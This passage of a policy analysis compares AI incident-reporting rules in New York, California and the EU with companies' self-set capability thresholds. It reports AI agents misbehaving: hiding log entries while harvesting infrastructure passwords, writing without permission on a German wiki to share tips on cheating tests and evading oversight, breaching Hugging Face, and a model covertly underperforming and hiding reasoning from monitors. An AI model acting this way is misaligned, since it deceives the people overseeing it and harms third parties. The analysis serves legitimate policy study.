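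Amending the act through the legislature is the surer route. From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report, which can recommend changes to the act. In the meantime, large developers must send DIGIT quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries could include a near miss if the developer chose to assess it.

### One incident under two deadlines

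California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Early accounts of the New York deal, including *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), mentioned only the determination. The reasonable-belief wording, which survived from the original act, makes a large difference because the 72 hours can start before the developer has made a determination.

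In March 2027, an imaginary developer has an unreleased model doing research inside the company. On 1 March an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity log. On 8 March investigators recover the missing entries and find that the model deleted them to hide that it was collecting passwords for a power company's control systems. After studying the statute, the developer's lawyers conclude on 22 March that this is a critical safety incident.

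| If the count starts on | Because | California report due | New York report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The engineer saw the gaps | 16 March | No count yet, since gaps alone prove little |
| 8 March | Investigators knew what the model had done | 23 March | 11 March |
| 22 March | The lawyers reached their conclusion | 6 April | 25 March, but only if the earlier facts did not support a reasonable belief |

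New York's deadline here is 11 March, on the sensible reading that the earlier of the statute's two starting points counts. If a company could always wait for its own determination, the words about reasonable belief would have no effect. But the statute joins the two starting points with "or" and does not say which one governs, so a developer might claim to have until 25 March. California's most natural date is 23 March, though a developer that equates discovery with a legal conclusion could wait until 6 April.

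In practice, New York's deadline may shorten California's. A developer that reports an incident to DIGIT on 11 March has to explain why it qualifies, and could hardly tell California later that it had not yet discovered the incident by then. The developer would therefore owe California a report by 26 March at the latest. New York's deadline has this effect only if California can find out what New York received. DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

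If the passwords put someone's life in imminent danger, California's 24-hour deadline applies in New York too.

### Vague wording and too many reports

Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit against the original definition. The act gave no baseline for measuring an increase in risk and no minimum size for the increase. If a coding agent is asked to fix one bug and also rewrites a neighbouring file, it has done something no user requested, but nobody would think that shows an increased risk of mass harm. If the agent cannot open a database, finds a colleague's password and uses it to get in, two careful lawyers could disagree about whether that shows an increased risk.

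The penalties would have encouraged companies to report when in doubt, because missing a required report could have cost $10 million, while filing an unnecessary one would only have taken time. With thousands of agents at work in each company, even a small share of doubtful cases could have given a new office many reports to review. Wei and Heim consider voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, and a state could use voluntary channels for the doubtful cases.

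Arnold and Llerena reply that a short report is a small burden, which is true of the paperwork. The original act required the same brief items as California's law, except whether the incident involved internal use. The larger burdens are that someone has to investigate each odd event within 72 hours to decide whether it counts, and that the report is a written admission of danger. The original act sent reports directly to the Attorney General, who enforced the law, and did not exempt them from public records requests. The 2026 version does exempt them, which makes reporting less risky for developers, but it also no longer requires most of the reports.

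The replacement is not much more precise, since its deception category also lacks a baseline. New York could have kept near misses and made the definition less vague by naming events an engineer can observe, such as a model reaching the internet from a test network its developer had closed off. A company can usually confirm such an event within 72 hours, without first estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

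## A German website taken over by AI agents and the EU's serious incident rules

In May 2026, about two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) first made this public on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed it. The EU's AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents, but it is hard to say whether an event with no deaths, injuries or obvious damage qualifies.

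### What happened on the wiki

Independent researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents exchanged advice on cheating in OpenAI's tests, getting around the company's restrictions and hiding their behaviour. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages and carried on. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

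It is unclear when OpenAI found out, and its statement gave no date. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months and stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down, which would put the discovery in about July.

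OpenAI said it had treated the event as misalignment, meaning that a system had failed to follow human intentions, and that the event resembled cases it had already made public. It also said the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's code of practice, but concedes that the incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

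The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI rejected that description, according to Geo News' longer version of the Reuters report (2026). The label matters because the code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches but none for reporting misalignment.

### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

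1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
3. an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "directly or indirectly" cover cases where other people's decisions come between the AI system's output and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) gives the example of a system that analyses a medical image incorrectly. A doctor relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The system led to the harm indirectly, even though the doctor chose the treatment.

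The harm must have happened, even if the cause was indirect. If a second doctor had spotted the error before treatment began, there would have been no serious incident. Near misses therefore do not count under either of the Act's reporting duties, which share the same definition. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but the final Act left those words out, much as New York later dropped its near-miss clauses.

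The third kind of harm is the broadest, because a company can infringe someone's rights without injuring them or costing them money. A recruitment system that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could qualify. The other three kinds set a high bar in terms that the Act barely defines, which industry has criticised, according to DLA Piper. The draft guidance clarifies these terms a little. For property damage, the factors are the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). For environmental damage, the guidance borrows from older EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage.

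### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a company builds a hospital triage tool on an OpenAI model, and the tool sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. If the patient dies, the company must report to the national authority. OpenAI may also have to report to the AI Office if its model contributed to the mistake.

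Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It does not have to prove the link first. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of EU law;
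- 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough to require an immediate report;
- 15 days for everything else.

In Taylor Wessing's summary of the draft guidance, the deadlines instead begin once the provider both knows of a potentially serious incident and has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. For example, a clinic might tell a provider on 1 June that a patient has suffered serious harm after the provider's software misread a scan, and the provider's engineers might conclude on 12 June that the software was probably at fault. Under the Act's wording, the provider must then report immediately, and by 16 June at the latest. If the 15 days started only on 12 June, it could wait until 27 June. A slow investigation would then give the provider longer to report, as it might under California's law. The Act's wording is the safer guide, especially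 since it lets a provider submit an incomplete first report and complete it later.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The medical imaging example and the tests for property damage come from that draft, and the final version could change them.

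Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But TechStory reports that in May EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. The package does not delay the rules for general-purpose models. No one has to report under Article 73 until the rules that make a system "high-risk" apply, so delaying those rules should delay the reporting duty too, if the package took effect as agreed.

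OpenAI would not have had to file an Article 73 report for the German event even if the duty had not been postponed, because agents that solve technical problems in a company's tests are not a high-risk system under the Act. Nor were the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would not have had to report that event either.

### General-purpose models under Article 55

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of these models to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It doesn't specify a number of days.

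The code of practice fills this gap for companies that have signed it. Its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is voluntary, and a company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Its deadlines depend on what the model led to:

| What the model led to | First report due within | Imaginary example |
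|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An agent destroys a water company's control systems |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights | 5 days | A model copies its own weights to an outside server |
| A person's death | 10 days | A user dies after following a chatbot's advice on drug doses |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | An agent deletes a firm's only copy of its accounts |

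Each deadline runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved, even if it isn't certain that the model caused the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, for instance, that reasonable suspicion is enough when critical infrastructure has broken down.

A European report must also include much more than a Californian one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents as the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company can leave the root cause out of its first report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

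To make companies less afraid of filing, the code says that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission repeats this with its published reporting template for these incidents. The code also says that relevant evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident, so signatories are supposed to keep track of information before anything goes wrong. This would help in a case like the German one, where investigators would want records from months earlier.

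The five-day category does not fit the Act's definition well, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Signatories have probably agreed to report any serious breach, whether or not it causes one of those harms. If the deadline covered only breaches that did, the part about stolen model weights would almost never apply, since such a theft rarely hurts anyone straight away. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, so a company that had not signed could argue that it only has to report a breach that causes one of the four harms.

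At least for signatories, the code goes further than California's law on this point, because California counts the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the German event

Nobody died or fell ill because of the posts, and a dormant wiki is not critical infrastructure. The agents interfered with someone else's site and wasted its moderator's time, but this is hard to call serious harm to property, because most wikis keep earlier versions of their pages and a moderator can usually undo unwanted edits. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, goes through the same list and also finds no published evidence that the event infringed obligations protecting fundamental rights. That finding could change if the posts turned out to contain personal data, such as the names and passwords of real people.

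The cybersecurity category is the closest fit. The agents got past the restrictions on what they could do and deceived the site's security systems, according to The Brussels Times. The attempted tampering looks worse than the posts. But the site invited anyone to edit it, and no published account describes stolen data or lasting damage. The code sets no numerical threshold for "serious". On the known facts, this was probably not a serious breach, and OpenAI probably did not have to file an incident report. If it was, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning that its agents were involved, and the report was overdue by the time Reuters published.

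Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. Nolan and Hennis understood him to mean a report about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the German event. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, though none of this coverage says so. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the two events.

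Hennis suggests that OpenAI might have reported the event even if it fell below the threshold, because it had just promised to disclose more and arguing for a narrow definition would have looked bad. Euractiv, by contrast, says OpenAI reported only the worst of its known incidents and concludes that it may be interpreting the reporting duty rather narrowly.

Euractiv's other example is RubyGems, an online library of software. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. It had not filed a formal report. Under the code, the deadline starts once a company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused a serious breach, even if it has not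 confirmed this. The AI Office would therefore have to judge how strong the researchers' evidence was and whether what they described amounted to a serious breach.

OpenAI itself first decides whether it must report an incident. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company follows the code, says that staff investigate a potential safety incident and then analyse whether any law requires a report. If they decide one does, they gather the information and send it to the authorities. The summary does not explain how they resolve doubtful cases.

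A report would have gone to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, so the public and the wiki's moderator would not have learned from it what was going on.

### The Hugging Face breach and models still in testing

The Hugging Face breach is a much easier case under the code, because the agents carried out a cyberattack on another company. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July, ten days before the deadline under the most natural reading of California's law. The breach may also have met the Act's own definition. The agents used stolen credentials and got into accounts on other services, and exposing personal data can infringe EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

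Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that phrase describes tests that a company means to run outside the laboratory, and it may not cover a test that left the laboratory by accident. OpenAI could say that its agents were still in testing, and that the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype it never meant to release.

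The exemption is harder to use for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, its tests no longer came before release. But if the prototype had acted alone in attacking Hugging Face, the damage would have been the same, and the developer would have had a reasonable argument that the Act did not apply. This could become a large gap in the Act's coverage, because a company's most capable models are often the ones it has not released.

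The code supports the opposite conclusion, because it asks signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. OpenAI's summary is partly consistent with this, since it covers the company's released models and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around oversight. This is a reason to expect signatories to report such events, but a code meant to help companies comply with the Act can hardly cancel an exemption in it.

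The doubt also applies to the German event. The agents' posts suggest they were working on the kind of tasks OpenAI uses to train and test models, and OpenAI has not said which model they were running on. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

### Findings that change a model report

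The code has another channel to the AI Office, and it does not depend on harm. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the office a model report. This describes the model, its systemic risks and the safeguards against them, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include:

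- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance after further training or with new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss that involved the model or a similar one;
- a development that casts serious doubt on the evaluations behind the report.

Of these, only serious incidents and near misses require something to have gone wrong. A company would probably have to update the report if it found that its model followed safety rules only when the model could tell it was in a test. If further training took a released model from breaking into 2 practice networks to 35, that would count as a change in what the model can do. If the same jump came with a new model, the company would describe it in that model's first report, before release.

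This duty fits the German event better than the incident rules do. The agents were telling one another how to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide from its monitoring. If they succeeded, some of the test results may have been wrong, and the company may have relied on similar results to argue that a model was safe. OpenAI would have had to consider this for any model on the EU market similar to the one on the wiki, whether or not the wiki was damaged.

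But an update is a weaker form of disclosure than an incident report. It has no deadline in days, and the company can complete a new risk assessment before it updates anything. An update covers the model's risk, so it might include little about the wiki. The company also decides whether a change is material, as Kwon and Casper found. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the broader complaint that developers choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these choices as decisions.

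OpenAI's summary gives three examples of when the company would update a model report: a material change in capabilities, a use that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. It omits near misses, which the code mentions alongside serious incidents. These are only examples, so OpenAI may well count near misses in practice. But an employee relying on the summary could conclude that the German event required no update because it was not a serious incident.

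The code also requires signatories to review their whole safety framework, the document that sets out how they assess and limit severe risks, if a near miss is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. If the review leads to changes, the company must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of its confirmation, with a log explaining how and why the framework changed. The office might therefore first learn of a near miss from that log. If the company saw no need to change the framework, the office might not learn of the near miss this way.

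### Enforcement before and after August 2026

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Both OpenAI events began during that year. If the company had broken its reporting duty in June or July 2026, the office could have asked for an explanation but could not have compelled one or imposed a fine. On 31 July the Commission was still only in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

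Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation.

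In August, the EU AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. By October, it was asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

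Whether the office could fine OpenAI over the German event depends partly on when the company found out. If staff first learned of it in mid-August, any duty to report arose after the new powers began. If they knew in early July, even a 15-day deadline would have passed before August. The Commission could then argue that the failure continued for as long as OpenAI filed nothing, and OpenAI could reply that any infringement was complete on the day it missed the deadline. A fine for failing to report looks unlikely, because it is doubtful that the event was a serious incident.

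The AI Office can get the facts more easily by asking OpenAI when it discovered the agents, which models they ran on and whether it reconsidered any model reports. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". OpenAI could therefore be fined for a misleading answer about the wiki even if it never had to report what its agents did there.

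## OpenAI's Astra model and the capability thresholds companies set for themselves

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. Nothing had gone wrong, so the incident rules in California and the EU did not apply. OpenAI was acting on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it had promised to take certain steps. Each company writes its own thresholds, decides when a model has crossed one, and usually has wide discretion over whom to tell.

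### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's staff had reached their conclusion the night before. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it wrote for itself. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, called High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

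- find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The announcement came quickly but included no scores and named no tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. The official gave no date, so the government may have heard before the public or at about the same time. The quote is about the delay and does not show whether officials saw any test results.

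OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer, but *Path to Astra* (2026) links that pause to the Hugging Face breach, not to the Astra finding. The Astra finding led the company to pause any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Work that met the rules continued. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

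On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model. The federal government had reviewed Astra before the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). The White House does not plan to publish its framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers had to look for.

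### What OpenAI measured and what it withheld

Most of the scores appeared on release day in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
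| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI discounts this result because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, but recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on those too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

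The strongest evidence came from longer trials in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. In one trial, Astra took 29 hours to compromise a widely used browser. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted its attack to that version in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

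Whether this evidence meets the definition of Critical is a matter of judgement. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular also reports successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI does not explain how its own experts' results fit with Irregular's. A sceptic could say that OpenAI declared the threshold crossed too soon, although declaring it too soon is safer than declaring it too late.

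OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their configurations and the details of the attacks, because many systems might still have the flaws. It sent its findings to the software's maintainers so they could fix the flaws. It also withheld an internal report on Astra's safeguards, parts of which could help attackers, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity use of the model to a small group of testers. These choices are sensible, but they mean readers can't check how well protected the browser was.

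### How a finding becomes a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps between a test score and a release:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level.
2. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.
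3. The group decides that the model has reached the level, decides that it has not, or asks for deeper study, such as testing by experts.
4. If the model has reached the level, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

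No single score settles the matter. The group weighs all the evidence, including how reliable each test is, and can disregard a result it distrusts. That makes sense when a model may have memorised the answers, but it means an outsider with all the scores could not work out whether the company had to act. The wording of the levels adds to the uncertainty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High cybersecurity threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded extremely high.

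The way OpenAI handles uncertainty makes the threshold easier to reach. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with California and EU rules, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This brought the decision on Astra forward by more than three weeks, whereas a company that waited for proof would have had nothing to announce until September.

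OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and during development as well for a Critical model. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

The company did not quite follow this plan. It did not halt all work on Astra, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after it had said that Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It could argue that the security rules it listed on 7 August were the missing safeguards, so its duty to halt ended almost immediately. But a promise to halt does little to restrain a company that can write the standard on the day it needs it. The Frontier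 Governance Framework uses the same definition for its top cyber tier but does not promise a halt. This omission matters because the law may hold companies to their published frameworks.

Some important findings have no threshold. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it can better control what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. In some tests where staff told it to sabotage OpenAI's systems, it avoided detection. The Preparedness Framework sets levels for only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The framework lists a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research. OpenAI's August announcements about Astra covered its hacking ability, but the public learned about the monitoring problem only on the day of release.

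### What the companies promise to tell others

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "will release information" about its results "for major deployments". Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not by itself require disclosure. OpenAI could have withheld the Astra finding until 3 September, or permanently if it had shelved the model. But the framework does not define "major", and elsewhere it counts some employee-only systems as deployments, so a wide internal rollout might qualify.

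The framework's transparency section includes no promise to notify a government. It does allow outside testing when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available. A separate clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge" that it is doing so.

Anthropic once made a more direct promise in the 2025 versions of its policy, which committed it to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline, known as ASL-2. The duty applied when Anthropic reached that conclusion, whether or not it planned to release the model.

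In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and withdrew a different commitment, to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's power to control them. Anthropic argued, in a passage quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument has some force, since a pause by the most careful company might only let a less careful one take the lead. But the change also affects disclosure. Staff, customers and business partners tend to notice when a company stops training its best model, and someone may well ask why. If the company keeps training, outsiders don't get that clue, so they depend more on its promises to disclose the problem.

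Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework. The framework also covers notice to governments, but in cautious terms. The company *aims* to share information if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The word "unmitigated" is important because a company that believes its safeguards work can conclude that the risk has been mitigated and that it has nothing to share.

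If each company had made the Astra finding on 6 August, their disclosure duties would have differed. OpenAI's framework required no announcement until a major deployment. Anthropic's 2025 wording would have required notice to the US government once the company decided the model needed stronger protection. Google DeepMind could have told officials nothing if it was confident in its safeguards. None of these clauses sets a deadline in days.

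OpenAI disclosed much more than it had promised, but other companies may not do the same. Announcing a dangerous capability can worry customers, but it can also advertise how good a model is. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public that September, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes them as trying to impress investors while reassuring governments. When disclosure is voluntary, it depends on how a company weighs these interests at the time.

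### How large a jump must be

Astra solved 38 percent of the FrontierCyber challenges. If a developer's current model solved 38 of 100 tasks on a different test and its next model solved 45, the difference could reflect a real improvement or chance. Two equally able models would differ by at least seven tasks in nearly a third of such comparisons. The results would be consistent with anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 21.

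If the next model solves 62 tasks, 24 more than the last one, luck is a poor explanation for the gain. Two equally able models would differ by at least 24 tasks in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. The real gain is probably between 11 and 37 points.

These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that every task is a separate draw. Both models would normally face the same 100 tasks, so comparing their results task by task can be more informative. If the new model solved all 38 tasks the old one solved and 7 others, the improvement would be more convincing than it looks from the totals.

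The size of the test also matters. Irregular's FrontierCyber result, a rise from 34 to 86 out of 226, is far too large to be explained by chance. The rise from 6 to 9 out of 10 on CyScenarioBench could be due to chance, judging by those totals alone. Irregular also measured how often each model succeeded over repeated attempts, and by that measure Astra's average rose by 32 percentage points to 59 percent, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

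Broad capability indexes have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group, rates GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 on its index, with a range of 153 to 157, and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156, with a range of 154 to 160. Noise would often trigger a rule that required a report for every one-point gain.

A real improvement does not necessarily make a model more dangerous. The 24 extra tasks might all involve old flaws that most companies fixed years ago, while the 7 extra tasks might include the one step that had always stopped the model from completing an attack on a power grid. Astra's 52 additional FrontierCyber successes included none of the seven hardest challenges, and a successor that solved just one of those might deserve more attention than one that solved 50 more of the others. Statistics can show whether a gain is real but not whether it makes a new kind of harm possible, so a disclosure rule needs a test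 for each.

### How effort and safeguards change a score

A score also depends on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 38 percent chance on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has an 85 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four. A developer could report either number honestly. Time matters too. If OpenAI's experts had ended the browser trial after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure, because Astra needed 29. They also let it use up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on what Astra can do.

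Outside testers often have less time. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning, but it could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

Safeguards can hide an ability that a model still has. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about making biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, partly because it refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, to be cautious, the score rose to 90 percent, above the threshold.

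The effect on hacking tests can be even larger. With its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack, compared with 92 percent under the looser settings for approved security professionals. An attacker who stole the model or bypassed its safeguards might get results closer to the higher figure. A company that tightened its safeguards between two tests could report a fall in dangerous ability even if the model's underlying ability had grown.

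The model may also be able to distort the result. When staff told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately missed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can underperform covertly, not that it is inclined to. Still, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform in secret, the company probably could not catch it reliably.

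A disclosure threshold based on scores would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools available, which safeguards are active and how refusals are scored. Without those details, a developer could stay below the threshold by choosing a weaker test, and two companies could report different scores for equally dangerous models.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have suggested a measure that avoids some of these choices. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the suggested measure was perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

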